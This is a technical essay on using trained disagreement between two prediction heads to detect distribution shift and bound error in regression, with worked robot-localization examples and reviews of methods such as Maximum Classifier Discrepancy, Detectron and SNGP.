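The localization figures are mean squared errors on the robot's afternoon run. The dSprites figures are mean absolute errors in the size and position of simple shapes, averaged over six shifts between coloured, noisy and "Scream" versions of the images. On dSprites, representation subspace distance, a method that aligns the geometry of the features, came closest to ABRNet, with an error of 0.258.

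With two types of sensor, ABRNet's average error was 17% lower than that of Maximum Classifier Discrepancy. The error fell most for ultra-wideband radio with motion sensors, from 2.10 to 1.58, and barely fell for Wi-Fi channel measurements with motion sensors, from 0.97 to 0.95.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the soft similarity, because ABRNet also uses mixed inputs and a discriminator. Xia and colleagues removed each part in turn and found that the error rose more without the disagreement training than without the mixed inputs, so the disagreement training contributes to accuracy. But they stopped training the heads to disagree and the extractor to bring them back into agreement together, and they measured only prediction error.

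The same applies to their map of errors in the flat. ABRNet's errors around the new cabinets were much lower than those of the other methods, which Xia and colleagues interpret as a sign that it is better at distinguishing readings unlike the source data. The mixed inputs could equally explain the lower errors. Showing detection would require comparing disagreement scores near the cabinets with scores elsewhere, before the extractor removes the difference, and they report no such scores.

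### Why alignment removes the signal

After Step C, low disagreement shows that the extractor has met its training objective. It does not show that the input resembles the source, or that the prediction is right. A small example with two features, z1 and z2, makes this concrete. On the source, z2 is always zero and the robot's distance from the west wall is 2·z1. After Step B, the heads are

h1 = 2·z1 + z2 and h2 = 2·z1 − z2.

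Both are perfect on the source, and they disagree by 2|z2|. Two afternoon readings, A and B, come from different places near the new cabinet:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 3 m | 5 m |
| Features before Step C | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.2) |
| Predictions before Step C | 4 m and 2 m | 4.2 m and 1.8 m |
| Disagreement before Step C | 2 m | 2.4 m |
| Features after Step C | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
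| Predictions after Step C | 3 m and 3 m | 3 m and 3 m |
| Disagreement after Step C | 0 | 0 |

Before Step C, a threshold of 0.5 m correctly flags both readings. Step C can reduce the disagreement only by bringing z2 to zero, and the simplest way to do that is to leave z1 unchanged. Afterwards the detector accepts both readings. The network's prediction is correct for A and 2 m off for B, as the average of the two heads was before Step C. The features (2.5, 0) would give the correct 5 m for B, but they produce the same zero disagreement as (1.5, 0), so Step C does not favor them.

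Step C has also made it impossible for a better head to correct the error on B. Before this step, A and B had different features, so a sufficiently flexible head could have placed both correctly. Now both have the features (1.5, 0), as do source readings taken 3 m from the wall. If the target consists of A and B in equal numbers, any head has an average absolute error of at least 1 m on it. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, alignment has reduced the distance between source and target features to zero for these heads but raised λ from 0 to 1 m.

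Running Step B again on the new extractor would not reveal the mistake either. Source readings with the features (1.5, 0) keep both heads' predictions close to 3 m, so pushing the heads apart there now reduces source accuracy. Low disagreement after this second attempt is evidence that the target features have moved inside the source support, but not that they have moved to the right part of it.

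Yang, Ren and Luo (2024) describe the same danger for regression in general. Matching the overall distribution of source and target features can pair inputs that have different labels. They prove that the target error is limited if the features match separately for each label value. Reading B violates this condition, but an engineer cannot check it directly because the target labels are unknown.

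In published training curves, the disagreement signal disappears as the model adapts to the target. In the house-number and traffic-sign experiments of Saito and colleagues, target accuracy rose as disagreement fell. Jiang and colleagues tracked the distance between the positions predicted by their two heads. In RegDA, the variant that adapted best, this distance increased at first and then gradually fell to zero, while both heads became more accurate on the target. In the other two variants, the distance either stayed small throughout or kept growing.

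If alignment is incomplete, the remaining disagreement between the heads may still carry some information about which inputs are unusual. Chang and colleagues plotted the podcast recordings on which their trained heads still disagreed strongly, using two-dimensional maps of the features. In the features of a network without adaptation, these recordings formed a group apart from the main distribution, which suggests that the remaining disagreement still picked out unusual recordings. In the adapted network's features, the same recordings lay inside the main distribution. This evidence is only visual. Such maps can distort distances, and Chang and colleagues report no detection score for the remaining disagreement.

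Replacing the two heads with a domain discriminator leads to the same conflict. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how much individual people like an image, tunes the length of training for two such methods until the discriminator's accuracy fluctuates around 0.5. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, that is the accuracy of guessing. In general, if alignment succeeds completely and source and target features have the same distribution, every score computed from the features has an AUROC of 0.5. (Maximum Classifier Discrepancy aims for less, namely target features that lie within the source support, and its feature plots still show some difference between the distributions.)

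Later methods still train the extractor to remove the disagreement. *Exploiting Aggregation and Segregation of Representations for Domain Adaptive Human Pose Estimation* (2024) trains two branches of a network to differ on the target, then trains the shared extractor to bring them together. The 2026 comparisons of regression methods also measure accuracy after alignment. In *CoRe-DA* (2026), which predicts surgical skill scores, the predictions of most methods compared collapsed towards the mean when source and target differed greatly. Two heads that predict the mean for every input never disagree, so their disagreement can't identify inputs outside the source distribution.

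*WhiteCon* (2026) likewise notes that aligning feature distributions does not ensure consistent regression outputs. It is one of a group of methods that use a small amount of labelled target data, which can expose an error like the one on reading B. An engineer who has no target labels but wants both adaptation and detection can save a copy of the extractor and heads after the first Step B and use only that copy to score inputs. Two-head detectors without an alignment step score inputs in much the same way.

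## Trained disagreement as a detector, and the comparison it needs

A copy of the heads saved after the first Step B keeps the disagreement that training the extractor would later remove. But Step B pushes the heads apart on any unlabelled inputs, even ones from the source distribution. A large trained disagreement is therefore evidence of a shift only if it exceeds what the same training produces on unlabelled source inputs. One can calculate this baseline for linear heads on a fixed extractor.

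### How far source accuracy lets the heads separate

Let v again be the difference between the two heads' weights, so that they disagree by |v·z| at features z. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the source, and let Γ be the same average over the target. Because the features are centred, Σ is the source covariance matrix. The mean squared disagreement is then vᵀΣv on the source and vᵀΓv on the target.

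Accurate heads have a small source disagreement. Suppose it is fixed at D. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)v turns this constraint into ‖u‖² = D, and the target disagreement becomes

uᵀ(Σ^(−1/2) Γ Σ^(−1/2))u.

For vectors of a fixed length, the maximum of such an expression is the squared length times the top eigenvalue of its matrix. The largest possible target disagreement is therefore κD, where κ is the top eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹Γ. The heads reach this maximum when Γv = κΣv.

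Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 on the source and 2.1 and 0.3 on the target. The ratios of target to source variance are 1.10 and 9, so κ = 9. If two heads differ only in their second weight, their root-mean-square disagreement is three times as large on the target as on the source. A "source-dissimilar" input here is one that lies far out along a direction in which the source varies little, and it may still lie within the source's support.

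Training the heads also removes the luck that affected a random pair. The earlier shift tripled the features' root-mean-square distance from the original centre. With 512 features, κ for that shift is 4,097, so trained heads can disagree 64 times as strongly on the target as on the source.

### The same training without a shift

If source and target have the same distribution, Σ = Γ and κ = 1. But training uses finite samples. In 512 dimensions, some direction will vary more in the target sample than in the source sample by chance, and the optimizer finds it.

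Statisticians call the matrix that compares two sample covariances in this way a Fisher matrix. *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (2015) describes how its eigenvalues spread out when the number of features and both sample sizes grow in proportion. Let c be the number of features divided by the number of target inputs, and y the number of features divided by the number of source inputs, with y below 1. Without any shift, the top eigenvalue approaches

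κ₀ = ((1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y))².

For 512 Gaussian features this gives:

| Source inputs | Target inputs | κ₀ | Ratio of root-mean-square disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| 5,120 | 5,120 | 2.55 | 1.6 |
| 51,200 | 51,200 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 5,120 | 50 | 20.3 | 4.5 |

If each head has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 m on the source sample, the two can disagree by at most 0.2 m there. With 1,024 readings from each period, training could still make them disagree by 0.75 m on an afternoon when nothing had moved. With 512 or fewer source readings, y reaches 1 and the ratio has no finite limit.

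A real shift may not raise the top eigenvalue above this baseline. If the target variance along one direction is a times the source variance, the top eigenvalue rises above κ₀ only when a exceeds √κ₀. With 1,024 inputs per period, tripling the variance along one direction leaves the top eigenvalue at its baseline of about 13.9, but with 5,120, it raises the eigenvalue from 2.55 to about 3.7. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) loosely compares the largest eigenvalue to a t-statistic, which also can't be interpreted without knowing its distribution when there is no difference.

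Comparing the target batch with held-out source data would be unfair, because training pushed the heads apart only on the target batch. Suppose source data are unlimited, so that Σ is known exactly, and the unshifted target batch has 1,024 readings. The trained heads then disagree 1.7 times as strongly on that batch as on fresh source readings, which gives an AUROC of 0.66 even though there is no shift to detect. With 50 target readings, the AUROC rises to about 0.85.

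For a fair comparison, the engineer can either score source and target inputs that were both absent from training, or repeat the whole training with a fresh source batch in place of the target batch. Holding inputs out leaves fewer for training, which matters here because halving 1,024 source readings leaves 512, the number at which κ₀ becomes infinite.

### The discrepancy distance and shifts that averages miss

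Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a distance between source and target that works with any loss function, including those for regression. Their discrepancy distance compares two predictors' average disagreement on the source with their average disagreement on the target, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of predictors in a chosen set. For two-class classification error, it is half the HΔH-distance of Ben-David and colleagues. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents it as extending Ben-David and colleagues' kind of bound to general losses.

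For squared loss and linear heads whose weight vectors have length at most Λ, the difference v can be any vector of length up to 2Λ. The distance is then

max |vᵀΓv − vᵀΣv| = 4Λ² · (largest absolute eigenvalue of Γ − Σ).

This eigenvalue and κ can correspond to different directions, because the discrepancy distance limits the size of the weights, while κ limits the disagreement on source data. In the two-feature example, the variances differ by 0.41 along the first feature and by 0.08 along the second, so the discrepancy distance comes from the first feature and κ from the second. κ is more useful for detection, because features that barely vary in the source data are the ones on which accurate heads can differ.

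Both measures depend only on Σ and Γ. If a shift leaves all second moments unchanged, every pair of linear heads has the same mean squared disagreement on source and target, however the engineer trains them. For example, suppose a single feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability on the source. On the target, it is 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Every target input lies outside the source support, yet the feature's mean square is 1 on both source and target.

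The individual scores do change, from |v| for every source input to 0 for three quarters of the target inputs and 2|v| for the rest. A threshold of 1.5|v| would catch that last quarter, which an average over the batch would miss. Heads with two layers could also respond to other properties of the distribution, but κ no longer describes them.

### An almost perfect score on images

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, turned Saito and colleagues' method into a detector by leaving out the step that removes the disagreement. After training the network on the labelled source images, they alternate between Step A and a version of Step B that measures disagreement differently.

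That measure is the difference in entropy, H(p₁) − H(p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the heads' class probabilities. Raising it makes the first head spread its probability evenly over all classes and the second concentrate on one. The loss falls to zero once the average entropy difference over the unlabelled images reaches 1.2. The detector scores an image by summing the absolute differences between the two heads' class probabilities.

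Trained disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the source was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the outside inputs were resized pictures from TinyImageNet. An ensemble of five classifiers reached 0.962. The ensemble's FPR95 was 20.6%, compared with 1.9% for trained disagreement.

The setting was favourable. The unlabelled training images were the test images themselves, half of them from outside the source. Yu and Aizawa also tuned the method and decided when to stop using 2,000 other images, 1,000 known to be from the source and 1,000 known to be from outside it. However, the AUROC avoids the unfair comparison described above, because the source and outside test images both went through the disagreement training.

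The detector also worked on images it had not trained on. With only 1,000 unlabelled images of each kind in training, its error on 9,000 others of each kind was 1.5%. Error here is the average of the two error rates at the best threshold. When Yu and Aizawa trained the detector on cropped TinyImageNet pictures and tested it on cropped pictures of scenes, the error was 0.5%.

Another of their experiments shows what happens as outside images become rare. The source was again CIFAR-100, with cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the outside inputs:

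| Unlabelled source images | Unlabelled outside images | Mean entropy difference, source | Mean entropy difference, outside | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.05 | 3.08 | 0.7% |
| 9,000 | 2,000 | 0.62 | 4.03 | 0.3% |
| 9,000 | 500 | 1.08 | 3.40 | 3.8% |

The required average of 1.2 explains the rise on source images. With 100 classes, the entropy difference cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.61, so 500 outside images among 9,500 can contribute at most 0.24 to the average, and the rest has to come from the source images. The loss would still push the average to 1.2 if the batch contained no outside images, so reaching that average does not indicate a shift.

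A regression head that predicts one number has no entropy, so this loss has no direct counterpart. The cap still applies, and an engineer can stop pushing the heads apart once their average disagreement on the target reaches, say, 1 m, to keep it from growing without limit. That average then reflects the engineer's choice, so only differences in disagreement between inputs can be informative. Keeping the original network for predictions is also sensible, since the disagreement training lowered classification accuracy by 5%.

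### Stopping before the heads disagree everywhere

The outside images in those tests came from other collections. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) addresses the harder task of recognising new classes within the same collection. Its method gives every unlabelled image the same arbitrary label, such as "cat", and fine-tunes a copy of the source-trained network on these images and the source images together. It fine-tunes a second copy with a different label, such as "ship", and scores each image by the average difference between the copies' class probabilities.

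If an unlabelled picture of a dog from the source is given the label "cat", the network learns that label late, because it conflicts with many correctly labelled dogs. When the image shows an unknown class, little in the source data contradicts the label, so the network learns it early. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on held-out source images is highest, because with longer training the copies disagree on source images as well.

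They prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network, assuming that the data form clusters of similar size, each containing a single true class. At that time the network fits the source labels and the arbitrary labels on outside images, but not the wrong labels on source-like images.

With five classes of CIFAR-10 as the source and the other five as the outside inputs, three such networks reached an AUROC of 0.89. An ordinary ensemble of five reached 0.80, and Yu and Aizawa's method reached 0.69. A classifier trained to separate the source images from the unlabelled batch, also with early stopping, reached 0.85. On CIFAR-100, split the same way, the figures were 0.81, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.66, in the same order. Half of the unlabelled images again came from outside the source, and the method needs at least a few such images in the batch.

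These are separate networks, but arbitrary labels would suit two regression heads too. Let one head learn the label c1 for every target input and the other learn c2, with weight α relative to the source loss. If a head can choose its prediction separately at each input, it minimizes p(h − f)² + αq(h − c)², where p and q are the source and target densities and f is the true function. The minimum is a weighted average of f and c, so the heads disagree by

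|c1 − c2| · αq/(p + αq).

This disagreement can never exceed |c1 − c2|, unlike the disagreement q/p in the earlier calculation. With labels of 0 m and 10 m and α = 0.1, the heads disagree by 10 m outside the source support, and by 0.9 m everywhere if nothing has shifted. If nothing has shifted and the flat is 10 m long, a head can also be up to 0.9 m off on source readings. Early stopping might reduce both effects, but the proof does not establish this for regression, because positions vary continuously and do not form clusters with one label each.

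### Testing a batch against fresh source data

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, build the missing comparison into their method, Detectron. Detectron takes a deployed classifier f and trains a second classifier g to agree with f on the source data but disagree with it on a small unlabelled batch. It trains up to five such classifiers in sequence, each trained to disagree only on the batch inputs where all earlier ones agreed with f. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with f.

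Detectron then repeats this training 100 times with fresh source batches of the same size. It reports a shift if the share for the target batch exceeds 95% of the shares from these runs. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The result applies to the batch as a whole and does not show that any single input is unusual.

A theorem motivates the comparison. Let f and g be fixed, and count their disagreements on n unseen source inputs and n unseen target inputs. If the distributions are the same, the target count is larger with probability at most

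½·(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. By symmetry, each count is equally likely to be the larger one, so this probability is half the probability that they are not tied. Ties are least likely when the disagreement rate is one half, which gives the formula. A probability above this limit therefore proves a shift.

The theorem alone is a weak basis for a test. For n = 10 the limit is 41%, so seeing a larger target count once proves almost nothing. The theorem also requires target inputs that g did not train on, which Ginsberg and colleagues consider impractical for small batches. Detectron reuses the inputs g trained on, and its false-alarm rate depends on the repeated runs rather than the theorem.

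The following table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each test detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Shift | Batch size | Deep ensemble, disagreement | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23 | 37 | 35 |
| | 50 | 74 | 83 | 92 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 10 | 97 | 97 |
| | 50 | 13 | 96 | 100 |
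| Heart patients from other health systems | 10 | 2 | 24 | 45 |
| | 50 | 32 | 82 | 100 |

The entropy version compares the entropies of the classifiers' averaged predictions. Trained disagreement beat the ordinary disagreement of a deep ensemble in every row, and by a wide margin on the tissue images. A simpler test, a classifier trained to tell source from target data, did nearly as well with 50 heart patients. It detected 98% of the shifts with 50 patients but only 15% with 10.

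In a test with 100 images, the gap between target and source disagreement was largest after about 50 training batches. With much longer training, the classifiers disagreed on nearly every image from both the source and the target, which made the test useless. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when disagreement on fresh source data is around 50%.

They leave regression to future work, but the comparison carries over. For two linear heads, the statistic could be the measured κ. Repeated runs on source batches would replace the random-matrix formula, so the features need not be Gaussian. Because κ depends only on the features, the labels would affect the test only through the extractor. A robot's consecutive readings resemble one another, so 50 consecutive afternoon readings should be compared with 50 consecutive morning readings, not with 50 drawn from across the flat.

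Detectron's weighting of agreement against disagreement does not carry over. It gives each target input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the batch size, so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one extra correct source prediction. This works because a classifier either agrees or disagrees. With squared loss, let f be the least-squares head and let g differ from it by v. For n source inputs, the terms that depend on v are

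n·vᵀΣv − (m/(m + 1))·vᵀΓv.

Doubling v quadruples both terms. The minimum is therefore at v = 0, where the heads are identical, unless κ exceeds about n. In that case, the disagreement grows without limit. Weighting the terms differently only moves this threshold. A regression version should instead set a limit on source error and maximize the target disagreement within it.

### From disagreement to a bound on the error

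An engineer may care less about whether the inputs have shifted than about how wrong the predictions could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use trained disagreement to estimate this for classifiers. Their disagreement discrepancy, Δ(h, h′), is the share of target inputs on which h and h′ disagree minus the same share on the source. If h′ is the true labelling function, disagreement with it is simply error, so

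target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, truth).

The last term is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic h′ to maximize Δ(h, h′) and assume that the true function's discrepancy is no larger. They measure the critic's discrepancy on held-out data and add a margin for sampling error. For their smallest test sets, which have 68 target images each, that margin is at least 18 percentage points at a failure probability of 1%.

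The critic is a linear function of the deployed network's features or of its raw class scores. The design therefore resembles two heads on one extractor, except that one head stays fixed. On 11 image datasets, with networks trained without adversarial alignment, a critic on the features gave an upper bound that held for every shift but was on average 28 percentage points above the true error. A critic on the class scores gave a bound that held for 99% of shifts, with an average gap of 15 points. The most accurate earlier method was off by 7 points on average, but it underestimated the error for 70% of shifts.

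The bound based on class scores held for only 75% of shifts when the extractor had been trained with a domain discriminator. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this failure, because a critic with a large discrepancy would make it easy to tell source from target features, which adversarial training prevents.

In regression, κ gives a similar bound. If the true function is linear in the features, with weights β, a head with weights w has error (w − β)·z. This has the same form as the disagreement between two heads, so the head's mean squared distance from the true function on the target is at most κ times that on the source. With κ = 9, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 m on the source can grow to at most 0.3 m on the target.

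That assumption fails in the corridor. A linear critic that agrees with the head on the source readings is the same line as the head, so the two also agree at x = 3, where the head is off by 2. A more flexible critic could disagree with the head there, but unless its outputs are limited, it could also disagree by any amount beyond x = 1.

Source and target often overlap, and in the overlap the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this makes the critic's bound needlessly pessimistic. They train a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs, then weight the disagreement loss on each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target. For critics on class scores, again without adversarial alignment, this reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of valid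 bounds from 98.9% to 93.4%.

With equal numbers of source and target inputs, applying the same weight to flexible regression heads would change the disagreement from q/p to (q/p)·q/(p + q). In the example where the robot spends more time in the kitchen, disagreement would fall from 4 m to 3.2 m in the kitchen and from 0.25 m to 0.05 m elsewhere. Without a shift, it would fall from 1 m to 0.5 m everywhere, so it would still have to be compared with the disagreement on fresh source data. A classifier good enough to supply the weights could also score the inputs by itself, as the comparison by Țifrea and colleagues illustrates.

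### Disagreement losses for more than two classes

Gradient descent cannot maximize a count of disagreements directly, so these methods minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, minimizing the loss used by either Ginsberg and colleagues or Rosenfeld and Garg may not maximize the disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a completely flexible critic.

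The loss of Ginsberg and colleagues rewards the critic for spreading probability evenly over all classes other than the one f predicts. With ten classes, consider an input that is twice as common in the target as in the source. To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with f on this input. But if source and target have equal weight, minimizing the loss gives probability 1/3 to the class that f predicts and 2/27 to each of the others, so the critic still picks the same class as f.

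Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the class that f predicts. They state that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, meaning that minimizing it also maximizes the discrepancy. An example with three classes contradicts this. If an input has probability 0.4 in the source and 0.6 in the target, the new loss is smallest when p = 0.4, regardless of how the critic divides the remaining 0.6 between the other two classes. If it divides this evenly, each gets 0.3, and the critic agrees with f when it should disagree. An uneven split can give the right answer, but minimizing the loss guarantees it only when there are two classes.

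It did better in practice, finding the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models. Marchant and colleagues also ran Detectron on the heart data with five levels of severity, repeating each test 500 times. The AUROC for telling shifted from unshifted batches rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50.

Two regression heads do not have this problem, because their squared disagreement is already smooth. For linear heads, the eigenvalue calculation finds the largest target disagreement exactly, so a better loss could not improve on it. With 50 target readings and 512 features, the main obstacle is the large disagreement that training produces even without any shift. Using fewer features would reduce this disagreement. With 20 features and 5,120 source readings, κ₀ falls from 20.3 to 2.7. However, removing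 features risks discarding the direction in which the target has moved.

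## Shifted inputs on which the heads agree, and source inputs on which they do not

An engineer who removes features may discard the direction in which the target has moved, and ordinary training can discard it too. The heads then agree on a shifted input, even when they differ elsewhere, no alignment has removed their disagreement, and the input lies outside the slab where a single pair of heads fails to detect shifts. Rare inputs, noisy labels and outputs of very different sizes can cause the opposite failure, in which the heads disagree strongly on source inputs. A rare source input does not count as "source-dissimilar", because the term means outside the source support.

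### Two readings with the same features

Suppose each reading consists of two values, x1 and x2. In the morning, x2 is always zero and the robot's distance from the west wall is 2·x1. Because x1 alone determines the distance, the extractor learns g(x) = x1. In the afternoon, a new cabinet produces the reading (1.5, 4) when the robot is 5 m from the wall. The extractor maps both this reading and the morning reading (1.5, 0), taken 3 m from the wall, to 1.5. If the two heads predict 3.0 m and 3.1 m for one of these readings, they predict the same for the other, so they disagree by 0.1 m on both. Adding more heads would not help, because each would also give both readings the same prediction.

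A network trained only to predict labels can ignore any input variable that does not help it do so. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) named this feature collapse. In the paper's example, two variables follow a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. Nothing in the training data determines how the network should treat the input (1, 1000), so the network may treat it exactly like (1, 0).

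Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and a detector that used the Mahalanobis distance of the features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. To estimate the best detection possible from the features, they also trained linear classifiers on images whose origin they knew. On a hard set of outside images, the error (one minus the AUROC) was more than 5% even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this is only an estimate of the limit.

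### Extractors that preserve distance

The usual remedy is to train the extractor so that inputs far apart keep features that are far apart. Formally, there should be positive constants L1 and L2 such that, for all inputs x and x′,

L1·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L2·‖x − x′‖.

The left inequality rules out feature collapse. The right one stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, but an extractor that gives every input the same features also satisfies it. Restricting only the output layer is therefore not enough. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) restricts only that layer and acknowledges that this secures only an upper bound.

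DUQ, the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, represents each class by a point in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest point as its uncertainty. A penalty during training keeps the gradient of the output close to a fixed length, so that the output changes with the input, but not too sharply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why this works speculative, because the penalty does not control changes at right angles to the gradient. DUQ needs classes, so it does not apply to regression. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on two larger image datasets until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

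Spectral normalization limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combined it with residual blocks in a method named SNGP. A residual block adds a correction r(x) to its input x. If r(x) and r(x′) never differ by more than α‖x − x′‖, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives

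‖(x + r(x)) − (x′ + r(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − α)·‖x − x′‖.

*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) states that a whole network is therefore guaranteed to preserve at least (1 − α)ⁿ of the original distance, where n is the number of blocks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, this is only 0.1%. A trained network may preserve far more, but the proof does not guarantee it.

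SNGP's output layer computes the variance of a linear model on fixed random functions of the features. If two linear heads are independent draws from that model's posterior, like the heads of Osband and colleagues, their expected squared disagreement is twice this variance.

The variance can be low where there are no training data, and disagreement shares this weakness. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) fitted SNGP to a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data. With 1,000 examples, the model was very uncertain inside the gap. With a million, it was as certain there as on the training data. The paper's own method, DUE, keeps the distance-preserving extractor but uses a Gaussian process whose variance stays high where there are no data.

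They also tested two older methods on telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876 with an unconstrained extractor, and 0.959 and 0.958 with a distance-preserving one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of preserving distances, because the two extractors also had different architectures. An ordinary classifier with the better architecture and no constraint reached 0.932.

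DUE's extractor does not meet the conditions of the proof either. Its normalization lets each layer stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3, the lowest limit that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. α can therefore exceed 1, in which case the lower bound is no longer positive. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that the layers that shrink an image do not preserve distances, so DUE's uncertainty has no guarantee.

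One newer remedy, an option in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), avoids some of this by appending the raw input to the features. Two inputs are then at least as far apart in the extended features as they are in the input space, so L1 is at least 1 for any network. In the cabinet example, the heads would receive x2 again, but they would still have to give it different weights to disagree, and ordinary weight decay would shrink both weights to zero.

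Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained network alone and take features from an earlier layer, where collapse has not yet happened. They choose the layer that separates the classes best among those that still show enough variation within each class. That rule needs classes, but they mention an earlier regression method that combines models built on all the intermediate layers. (The older methods have not disappeared: *probly* (2026), a software library, still includes DUQ.)

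The most direct evidence on regression comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated labels from random functions with a known distribution, so they could calculate the expected error at each input. Spectral normalization made the features of all eight neural methods they retrained preserve distances better. It raised the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and expected error by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that compute uncertainty from one network's features, but did not change it for ensembles and similar methods, which measure disagreement between models.

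They did not test two heads on one extractor. This setup belongs partly to each group, because its score is a disagreement but depends on a single set of features. Both heads lose any information the extractor loses, so they should benefit more than an ensemble does.

Preserving distance only helps with shifts that increase distance, however. Wizgall and colleagues also trained regression models on white wines and used each model's uncertainty to detect red ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines that were equally far from the training data:

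| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| SNGP, adapted to regression | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The last row shows that the chemical measurements still distinguish the wines almost perfectly at equal distance. Red wines have familiar values in unfamiliar combinations. The ensemble's disagreement reflected this only slightly, and SNGP's uncertainty hardly changed.

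### Heads that fall back on the average label

Heads can also agree because they make the same mistake. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which for squared error is the average label. They attribute this to trained weights responding mainly to a few directions that matter in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their length along these directions, so their features shrink from layer to layer until the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, determine the output.

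Suppose the two heads are

h1 = 4.0 + z1 + 0.6·z2 and h2 = 4.1 + z1 − 0.6·z2,

and that z2 is zero on the source. The heads disagree there by 0.1 m. A reading with the features (1, 2) gets predictions of 6.2 m and 3.9 m, so a threshold of 0.5 m flags it. If the extractor shrinks these features to (0.1, 0.2), the predictions become 4.22 m and 4.08 m, and the detector accepts the reading. If the robot is really 9 m from the wall, both heads are off by almost 5 m.

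The bias terms are similar here, but heads fitted to the same labels can have different bias terms. A least-squares head with a bias term predicts the average label at the average feature vector m. If m is zero, the bias terms of two heads trained on the same examples both equal the average label. Otherwise they differ by |v·m|, where v is the difference between the heads' weights, and the heads still disagree by this amount when the features are zero.

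Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, two of them with continuous labels. For one, they trained networks on images of skin lesions and then applied them to patients from other countries. For the other, the networks estimated age from photographs of faces blurred to varying degrees. Each network predicted a mean and a standard deviation. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test images from the training images, the closer the predictions came to a single Gaussian with the mean and spread of the training labels.

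Kang and colleagues trained these networks without squared error, but they used it to train others to predict the reward for each possible answer about a photograph. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward is −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for abstaining. As noise in CIFAR-10 photographs increased, the predicted rewards moved towards these averages.

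Age estimation also provided an exception. When Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the predicted ages rose. They suspect that the network processed the rough texture as wrinkles. Two heads on that extractor might agree here as well, since both would receive the same misleading features. Kang and colleagues compared predictions with a constant, not with those of a second head, so the heads' agreement is an inference in both cases.

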